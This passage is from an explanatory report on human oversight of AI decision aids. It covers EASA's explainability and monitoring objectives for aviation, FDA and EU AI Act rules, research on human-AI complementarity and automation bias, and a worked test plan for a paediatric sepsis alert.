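An aid that compares airports for the diverting crew is therefore at Level 1B. If it also set up the approach by itself, it would probably move to Level 2A, and the manufacturer would have more objectives to meet.

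Pilots already have some protection from older rules. Under CS 25.1302, a specification for large aeroplanes, equipment must help the crew manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make with it. EASA found no equivalent for air traffic control, where the European regulation covers controllers' fatigue and stress but has no human factors requirements for the design of their equipment.

### What counts as a good explanation

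From Level 1B upwards, EASA expects the developer to identify which outputs need an explanation. It judges the explanations by five attributes, shown here with hypothetical examples from the diversion display.

| Attribute | What the developer should ensure | Diversion display |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The explanation is clear and unambiguous | "Lands 3 minutes before the storm" |
| Relevance | The user can judge from it whether the output is appropriate | Weather and arrival fuel for both airports |
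| Level of abstraction | The detail suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise | Full comparison while circling, one line near the deadline |
| Timeliness | It arrives when the user can act on it, with more on request | Well before 14:10, the limit for airport B |
| Validity | The explanation is valid | The storm really did affect the output |

Relevance comes closest to the idea that an explanation should help people verify an answer. EASA suggests that the explanation include the system's goal, any trade-off it made and the sources of its data. Sources matter because, for example, two pilots looking at weather data from different sources could disagree without realising why.

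Validity gets the least attention. EASA states it as an objective but suggests no way of demonstrating it, although plausible explanations can be unfaithful.

EASA's advice on how much detail an explanation should give is more doubtful. The agency notes that people who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while people who distrust it may ask for more. But a crew that trusts the aid too much is also the least likely to notice a wrong landing distance, and a shorter explanation could make them even less likely to notice it.

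EASA also sees no benefit in explaining an output in real time when the situation is time-critical, and allows the explanation to come afterwards. It counts what pilots learned in training as "latent" explainability, which they can draw on during the flight. Pilots therefore don't have to read an explanation when time is short, but they must rely on their training and on the tests the system passed before approval.

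### Confidence, monitoring and what to do next

EASA numbers its objectives, and those beginning with EXP concern explainability. Several of them turn the confidence figures and monitors discussed earlier into things a developer should provide:

- **EXP-04:** the system can indicate its confidence in an output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty.
- **EXP-05:** it can check that its inputs are within the tested conditions (the ODD), in both range and distribution.
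- **EXP-06:** it can check that its outputs stay within specified performance limits.
- **EXP-07:** it can check that confidence stays at or above the specified level.
- **EXP-18:** training and instructions tell users what to do when a monitor reports a problem.
- **EXP-19:** users learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them.

Suppose the manufacturer has tested the diversion aid only on dry and wet runways, and airport A reports ice. The input check should catch this. A separate output check might catch an arrival fuel figure higher than the fuel now on board. Under EXP-18, the manual would give the crew instructions for either case, such as using the ordinary landing tables or calling the airline's dispatcher. Under EXP-19, the warning has to reach the crew while they can still choose airport B.

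EXP-18 is easy to overlook, but without a procedure the crew would have to invent a response under pressure. The monitoring objectives themselves set no limit on missed errors or false rejections. The runway experiment showed that a working monitor can still miss many errors, so having one proves little until someone measures how well it works.

EASA also wants the system's inputs, outputs and exchanges with the user recorded. An airline could use these records to check whether crews are accepting recommendations outside the tested conditions, and investigators could use them to reconstruct what a crew saw before an accident.

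### Workload, errors and alerts

EASA lists workload management as one of seven human factors themes in Issue 2, but covers it under other headings rather than in its own section. Developers should keep interfaces simple to limit cognitive load, and weigh the detail in an explanation against the effort of understanding it. A Level 2 system should be able to switch between speech, visual signals and touch, so that it doesn't speak to a pilot who is already talking to a controller. EASA would at first have the system propose such a switch and let the user overrule it, which should reduce the risk of unexpected display changes.

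The human factors objectives do not include a workload limit or a workload measure such as the NASA-TLX. A manufacturer could follow all this advice and still build an aid that adds to the user's workload.

EASA expects AI to bring new kinds of human error. Pilots may rely on a system without understanding its limits, or leave a task undone because they think the system is doing it. They will also have more outputs to acknowledge and approve, which gives them more chances to press the wrong button. When an AI system replaces one of two people who check each other, EASA wants the new procedure to be at least as effective as the old one. This standard is demanding if applied strictly, because the second person may have caught mistakes that nobody recorded.

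The remaining error objectives deal mainly with mistakes in what the user enters or does. The system should tolerate these mistakes, help the user detect them and offer a way to correct them. For example, it could read back a value before acting on it, or alert the crew if they have not changed radio frequency when expected. These measures help when a pilot enters the wrong airport, but much less when the system gives a wrong answer to a correct entry.

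When the system fails, it should diagnose the fault, tell the user how the fault affects its output, and propose a solution. The alert has to fit the colours and sounds already used on the flight deck, where red is reserved for warnings. But if the database contains the wrong runway length, the software may be working normally and have no fault to report, so the crew would need to notice that the length looks wrong.

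### From guidance to aviation rules

In November 2025, EASA began turning this guidance into rules by publishing a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation ran until 10 March 2026.

*Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, reports EASA as saying that the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be. It would also stop safety-related systems from learning while in use, so developers would have to train updates offline and release them through a controlled process. This should help human validation, because what a crew learns about the aid's behaviour stays true until the next update. Waller's slides on the agency's plans, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show over-reliance moving from the ethics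 objectives to human factors, where it becomes a problem for the interface designer.

The proposed specifications are general, so EASA still has to connect them to its existing rules for aircraft, crews and air traffic control. It planned to do so in a second proposal in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). That proposal does not seem to have appeared by early September 2026. EASA's late-July list of consultations showed only the first, and its September conference paper on its AI work did not mention a second.

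EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds guidance on symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on its opening chapters, describes two ways of overseeing such systems. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring. Neither is a form of decision assistance, and remote oversight would put a person in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator.

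### When US software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts by asking whether decision support software is a medical device at all. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software falls outside device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as laboratory results or guidelines.
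- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. So that doctors can review recommendations independently, a developer should explain in plain language who the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the doctor when a patient's data are missing or unusual.

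The revision relaxed the FDA's 2022 policy of treating software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

Software for time-critical decisions still counts as a medical device, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA linked this lack of time to automation bias, which it considered more likely when people must act urgently and cannot weigh other information. One example it gave of a device was software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician.

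The alert for the feverish child would therefore be a device even if it displayed the lactate result, its time and every step of the calculation. A tool used the next morning might meet all four conditions, and so not be a device, if it listed the guideline's options for continuing or stopping antibiotics, with the test results and the relevant passage beside each.

The time rule is sensible because an explanation offers no protection if nobody has time to read it. The rest of the test is more lenient, since it requires only that a doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Well-documented software could qualify even if nobody ever opened the documents.

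### Designing for foreseeable mistakes

Manufacturers of software that counts as a medical device commonly follow IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering, which the FDA recognises. The manufacturer first describes who will use the device, on which patients and in what surroundings. It then identifies what users could do wrong, what harm might follow and in which situations. It designs the interface, tests early versions to find problems, and tests the finished version with users on the scenarios that matter most for safety.

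A "use error" under the standard is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The term does not imply that the user is to blame. Suppose doctors often dismiss the sepsis alert because its button looks like the one that closes an ordinary message. The manufacturer should first change the button. A warning in the manual is a weaker remedy because the two buttons would still look alike.

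The manufacturer can choose scenarios for the final test by how severe the possible harm is. This suits rare errors, whose frequency is hard to estimate before anyone has used the device. But IEC 62366-1 is not specific to AI, so the manufacturer has to decide on its own to include scenarios in which an alert is wrong or no alert appears for a sick child. Otherwise, it will learn nothing about automation bias from the test.

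### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
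- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26 also requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to dismiss an alert arguably lacks that authority, even if the interface has a button for rejecting it.

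These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the *National Law Review* reported that month. The later date would cover most AI in medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to aviation, but Article 108 requires EASA to carry the Act's requirements into its own rules.

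### The sepsis alert under each set of rules

The table applies the four sets of rules to the fictional sepsis alert. EASA has no authority over hospitals, so its row shows what a similar approach would require.

| Rules | Would they cover the alert? | What the manufacturer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Yes, because the decision is time-critical | Meet device requirements, however clear the reasons on screen |
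| IEC 62366-1 | Yes, if used to support approval | Find likely use errors and test the finished interface |
| Article 14 | Probably, from August 2028 | Let doctors understand, question and reject the alert |
| EASA's objectives | No, but it would resemble Level 1B | Indicate confidence, detect untested patients and provide a fallback procedure |

The difference is clearest when the patient is a three-week-old baby and the manufacturer has tested the software only on older children. Under Article 14, the doctor must be able to understand this limit and notice unexpected performance, but the Act does not specify how the display should help. Under EASA's approach, the software would compare the baby's age with the tested range, so the doctor would not have to remember to do so, and the doctor would have instructions for what to do if the age was outside that range.

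A wrong estimate for a ten-year-old within all the tested limits is harder to catch. The estimate might pass all the software's checks, and the doctor would then have to find the error by examining the child. None of the four sets of rules specifies a minimum share of such errors that doctors must catch.

### Whether people can do the overseeing

Critics argue that rules like these give people a job they cannot do. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people often cannot provide the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable. Bainbridge had earlier raised much the same objection about plant operators.

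*Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians with AI training in Qazi and colleagues' first trial still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors.

Pilots' organisations accept part of the criticism. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that a system might invent an answer at the limits of its ODD without alerting the user, but the association still wants humans to remain the only decision-makers. African Pilot (2026) reported that other pilots' groups warn against over-reliance but argue that people can recognise when something looks wrong even though the data appear normal. That is sometimes true, particularly when a pilot can see the weather or a doctor can see the child, but it helps little with a plausible number that nobody can compare with anything.

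In its paper for the September conference, EASA (2026) states that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how training, alerts and the means of overriding the system support it. EASA also wants evidence that the system performs safely, so the human check is only one layer of protection. The AI Act likewise has separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, and treats oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain.

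According to EASA, an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses in its own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The FDA's fourth condition is similar but less strict, because it requires only that review be possible.

EASA's principle would be a fair answer to the critics if it were applied to each output separately. The diverting crew can check the arrival fuel with a rough estimate in half a minute, so a regulator could give some credit for that check once simulator tests show that crews do it and catch errors. The crew cannot independently verify a forecast of where the storm will be in 20 minutes, so the manufacturer should have to show that the forecast is reliable enough without their check.

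## Testing the person and the system together

No rule sets a minimum share of AI errors that people must catch, so whoever introduces an aid has to set one. The right minimum depends on how the person's corrections and mistakes combine with the system's.

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong in 5% of cases. The person who reviews its answers catches 40% of the errors, which leaves errors in 3% of cases. The person also wrongly overrides 3% of the correct answers, which adds errors in another 2.85% of cases (3% of 95%). The pair therefore errs in 5.85% of cases, more than the AI alone. If the person caught 60% of the errors and wrongly overrode only 1% of the correct answers, the pair would err in 2.95%. The general rule is:

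pair's error rate = (AI's error rate × share of errors not caught) + (AI's accuracy × share of correct answers overridden)

Overriding correct answers does so much harm because the AI gives 19 of them for every wrong one. The pair beats the AI alone only if the person is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one. In the example, overriding 40% of wrong answers and 3% of correct ones gives a ratio of about 13, which is too low, while 60% and 1% give a ratio of 60, which is high enough. If a better model errs in only 1% of cases, the ratio has to exceed 99, so a reviewer who improves on a weaker model can make a better one worse.

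The rule also counts every error equally, which can be misleading. Suppose 10,000 children visit an emergency department and 34 have sepsis. An alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would miss seven of them and wrongly flag 997 children without sepsis, an error rate of about 10%. A doctor who dismissed every alert would cut the error rate to 0.34% but miss every child with sepsis. Testers should therefore apply the rule separately to children with and without sepsis.

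When a task has more than two possible answers, a person who rejects the AI's wrong answer may still choose another wrong one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the person and the AI can also settle on an answer that neither first proposed. For these tasks, testers have to record both whether the person overrode the AI and whether the final answer was right.

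### What to measure

The basic measures of appropriate reliance are the share of AI errors that the person catches and the share of correct AI answers that they override. Testers also need to measure the accuracy of the person alone, the system alone and the two together on comparable cases.

A test gives more detail if people record a judgement before they see the AI's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) classifies each case by whether the first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. The table shows the four patterns in which either the first judgement or the AI's answer was right, but not both, with invented counts from 200 cases.

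| First judgement | AI's answer | Final decision | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Person corrected the AI | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Person rejected good advice | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | AI corrected the person | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | AI misled the person | 2 |

Suppose both were wrong in three more cases and right in the other 165, and that the person never changed an answer the AI agreed with. The person alone would have made 28 errors, the AI alone 10, and the two together 10. The person would have made 18 fewer errors with the AI's help, but the pair would have done no better than the AI alone, because the person corrected five of the AI's errors and wrongly rejected its advice in five other cases.

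Campagner and colleagues report a "dominance trap" in clinical case studies, in which people can become less likely to correct an AI when it performs much better than they do. They also find that a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone, despite some automation bias, provided they tend to make different errors. Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's advice can change how they use that advice. If the real interface will not ask for this first judgement, a separate group working without AI gives a better comparison.

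Besides the pair's accuracy, a test should measure how much time and mental effort the task takes. The NASA-TLX can measure load, but measuring situation awareness requires asking questions during the task. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, Amazu and colleagues questioned people at three points in each scenario without pausing the simulation. They asked which alarm to check first, why an alarm had gone off, and what would change after the person's action. For people with AI support, some of the questions were about the AI's suggestion instead. Understanding a suggestion is different from understanding the plant, so a test that compares interfaces should ask everyone the same questions.

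Satisfaction and trust ratings cannot replace these measures. Zhu and colleagues report that clinicians rated their trust in AICare at 5.18 out of 7, although it did not clearly improve their accuracy. Ratings can also miss a benefit. In the plant experiment, AI support did not raise people's ratings of the procedures, but simulator records show that the group with AI recovered the tank pressure faster in the two easier scenarios. The AI made almost no measurable difference in the hardest scenario, which flooded people with alarms, and an average over all three scenarios would have hidden this.

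How often a doctor agrees with the AI overall doesn't show how well the doctor catches its errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of 200 cases, and two doctors each agree with it 95% of the time. One overrides exactly the 10 wrong answers and makes no errors. The other accepts all 10 and overrides 10 correct answers, which produces 20 errors.

### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each human-AI pair with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. To combine different kinds of score, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

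On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the system alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores typically vary by 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points. The pairs still did better than people alone (g = 0.64). Compared with the better of the two, the pairs did worse at choosing between fixed options (−0.27). They did better at creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19), but that gain could be due to chance.

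Pairs gained most when the person was better than the AI (0.46) and lost when the AI was better (−0.54). One experiment shows both results. When classifying bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge well when to rely on the AI. The small AICare test resembles the hotel review task, since the model alone was right on 80% of the ten kidney cases, more often than clinicians were with or without it.

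There are good reasons not to treat this benchmark as a final judgment on human checking. The law or safety may require a person to decide, in which case the AI alone is not an option and the relevant test is whether the pair does better than the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this. The benchmark is also slightly too strict, because whichever side scored higher in an experiment tends to have been partly lucky. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) instead estimates how well the pair could have done with the information it had. That would show, for example, that a doctor had noticed something useful about the child that never influenced the final decision.

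The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when the AI fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies. The typical study had a single session, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. When people saw explanations without feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.3), but the 95% credible interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

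None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. Good feedback is also hard to get in an emergency department. If a doctor gives antibiotics and the child recovers, the doctor may never learn whether the child had sepsis. Training on past cases with known outcomes is a practical substitute, and a test should include this training if future users will receive it.

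It is uncertain how far the 2024 result applies to newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022–23. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026). synthesised studies of generative AI and found much the same pattern. Across 420 papers, pairs did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, pairs did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This supports dividing a decision into stages, although the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of the figures may change.

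Results varied greatly in both analyses, and many of the tasks did not involve emergencies, so the averages cannot predict whether a particular sepsis alert will help. They are a good reason to measure the AI alone in every test, since a comparison with unaided doctors can hide that the doctors are overriding too many correct answers. A designer should not remove the doctor just because the AI alone does better than the pair. Test cases usually fall within the conditions the system was built for, and the doctor may be most valuable outside them, so the test should also include some cases outside those conditions.

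### Putting AI errors into the test

A test on ordinary cases contains too few AI errors to measure how often people catch them. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 200 cases contain about ten errors. If people catch four of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide to distinguish the reviewer who made the system worse from the one who made it better. Catching 40 of 100 errors would narrow the interval to about 30–50%, but a test would need about 2,000 ordinary cases to include 100 errors.

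Testers therefore have to insert errors on purpose. In AICare's test, the model was wrong on only two of the ten kidney cases, so any measured rate of catching errors would depend heavily on those two patients. A better test uses many different errors, because some can be much harder to spot than others.

The most useful errors for testing are ones the system made on past patients, shown with the confidence and explanation it gave at the time, because invented errors may be too easy to notice. The test cases should also include patients for whom the system wrongly showed nothing, and testers should count these separately from false alerts. Participants should know beforehand that the system makes mistakes, but not which cases contain them.

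Inserting errors into a test makes them more common than in real work, which changes how people behave. If one answer in five is wrong, people soon become suspicious, and they probably catch more errors but also override more correct answers. Suppose they catch 60% of errors and override 3% of correct answers in the test, but only 40% and 1% at work, where they are more relaxed. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time at work, the person and AI together would err in 4.85% of cases at the test rates, but in 3.95% at the work rates. The test would therefore overstate how many errors people catch, yet make the pair look less accurate than it is.

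Spreading the errors across more people reduces this problem. If 50 doctors each read 40 cases, and two of the 40 contain errors, the test includes 100 errors at the realistic rate of 5%. At three minutes a case, the test takes 100 hours of doctors' time. If one case in five contained an error, a test with 100 errors would take 25 hours. A compromise is to give one group many errors and another group few, then check whether their catch rates differ. Even a realistic error rate leaves some distortion, because people know that someone is watching.

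### From first trials to daily use

No single test can cover everything, so testing usually moves from cheap trials where nobody can be hurt to careful use with real patients.

| Stage | What it can show | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Early trials with users | Whether people find and understand what they need | Keen volunteers explore a mock-up in which the AI is always right |
| Simulation under time pressure | Whether people still check when busy | Scenarios suit the aid and leave out missing data and other patients |
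| Crossover or randomised comparison | Whether the new interface improves decisions | The old interface is unusually poor, or practice explains the gain |
| Silent running | Accuracy and number of alerts on local patients | Testers mistake good accuracy for a benefit to care |
| Staged introduction | Effects on real work | Training or staffing changes at the same time |
| Monitoring in service | Whether performance lasts | Staff review rejected outputs and never look at accepted ones |

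The usability standard IEC 62366-1 mainly concerns the first two stages. The simulation should include the most demanding moments of the job, such as an alarm flood or a second sick child, because an aid that works in quiet periods may fail when people need it most.

In a crossover comparison, each person uses both interfaces. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, so the test needs fewer participants, but what people learn from one interface carries over to the other. A doctor who has used the sepsis alert may keep checking lactate after the alert is gone. Testers can have half the participants start with each interface and give them different cases the second time. If carry-over is likely to be strong, randomly assigning each person to only one interface is better, though it takes more participants and can still leave small groups unevenly matched.

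During silent running, staff do not see the system's alerts. The hospital can use this period to adjust the alert threshold and to collect real errors for training and later tests. To avoid the problem found with the Epic model, it should score only outputs produced before doctors began to suspect sepsis. This stage also gives the cleanest measure of accuracy, because once the alert is live, a child treated early may never develop the signs that define sepsis, and a useful alert may then count as a false one.

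In a staged introduction, some departments start using the aid before others. Choosing the order at random makes it easier to separate the aid's effect from the effects of a mild winter or a new treatment protocol. The first weeks may not be typical. In the Nairobi clinics, for example, an early result would have missed most of the change that came after managers added coaching.

The hospital has to keep monitoring because its patients, software and staff habits all change. It cannot tell from override rates alone whether staff are still checking the system's outputs, so it also has to review a random sample of accepted outputs and the cases the system missed.

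### A test plan for the sepsis alert

The following hypothetical plan is for an alert shown to doctors when a feverish child may need urgent assessment for sepsis. On past records, the software flagged 80% of children with sepsis and 10% of those without it.

In the early trials, eight doctors and nurses work through ten cases while thinking aloud, and some cases have wrong or missing estimates. The design passes if all eight can find when the lactate sample was taken and none mistakes a missing estimate for a low risk. Small teams then use the alert in a simulated department with interruptions, and the designers fix any problem that delays treatment.

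For the main comparison, 100 doctors from several hospitals each judge 40 cases under a time limit, 20 with the alert and 20 with the ordinary record. Half of the doctors start with the alert and half with the ordinary record, and each case is shown with the alert to some doctors and without it to others. Each set of 20 includes five children with sepsis, of whom the software flags four and misses one. The software also falsely flags one or two of the other 15. At three minutes a case, each doctor needs two hours.

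With the alert, this gives 400 judgements of children whom the software correctly flagged and 100 of children whom it missed. At the 0.34% rate of sepsis mentioned earlier, finding 100 missed children in ordinary care would take about 147,000 visits. The hospitals could instead show the records of 25 missed children to four doctors each, which would take about 37,000 visits.

The hospitals write down the pass criteria before the first doctor takes part:

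| Measure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Sepsis that the software missed | Doctors recognise it in at least 60 of 100 judgements |
| Correct alerts | Doctors dismiss no more than 20 of 400 |
| All children with sepsis | Doctors miss fewer with the alert than without it, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero |
| Children without sepsis | Unnecessary urgent assessments rise by less than 3 percentage points, even at the top of the interval |
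| Workload | The NASA-TLX score rises by less than 10 points, even at the top of the interval |
| Time | Doctors take no longer on average to recognise sepsis |
| Situation awareness | Doctors are no worse at predicting how the child's condition will change |

The limits for missed sepsis and correct alerts come from the joint error rule. Doctors who only just meet both limits will miss 12% of children with sepsis: 8% whom neither they nor the software recognise, and 4% whose alerts they dismiss. The true rates could be worse than those measured in the test. At the unfavourable ends of the 95% intervals, doctors would recognise about 50% of the children the software missed and dismiss 7.6% of the correct alerts, so they would miss about 16% of children with sepsis, still fewer than the 20% the software misses alone. The real intervals would be somewhat wider because several doctors judge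 the same child.

An alert could meet the 60-in-100 limit and still do harm. Suppose doctors recognise 75 of the 100 children the software missed when they use the ordinary record, but only 60 when they have the alert. The absence of an alert may have reassured them. The 15-point difference is larger than its margin of error of about 13 points, so the hospitals should redesign how the screen looks when there is no alert, then test it again on new cases. The same applies if doctors fail any criterion. Deciding this beforehand prevents an argument about whether 57 is close enough to 60.

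A quarter of the children in this comparison have sepsis, so doctors will look harder for it than they would on an ordinary shift. The plan therefore continues with three months of silent running, in which the software assesses real visits but doctors don't see its alerts. A department with 200 visits a day would see about 60 children with sepsis in those three months. The software passes if it finds at least 45 of them and would have sent no more than 25 alerts a day. The estimate from past records is about 20 alerts a day.

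Four departments then switch on the alert on randomly chosen dates. Deaths from sepsis are too rare for the hospitals to judge the alert by them within a few months, so they compare how quickly children with sepsis get antibiotics and how many of these children doctors first send home. A named doctor can switch the alert off at any time, and must do so if reviewers find two children whose treatment was delayed because staff relied on the absence of an alert.

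After that, reviewers each month examine the case of every child later diagnosed with sepsis and a random sample of both accepted and dismissed alerts. If the developer changes the model, the hospitals repeat the silent running. If the change also affects what doctors see, they repeat the comparison with inserted errors.
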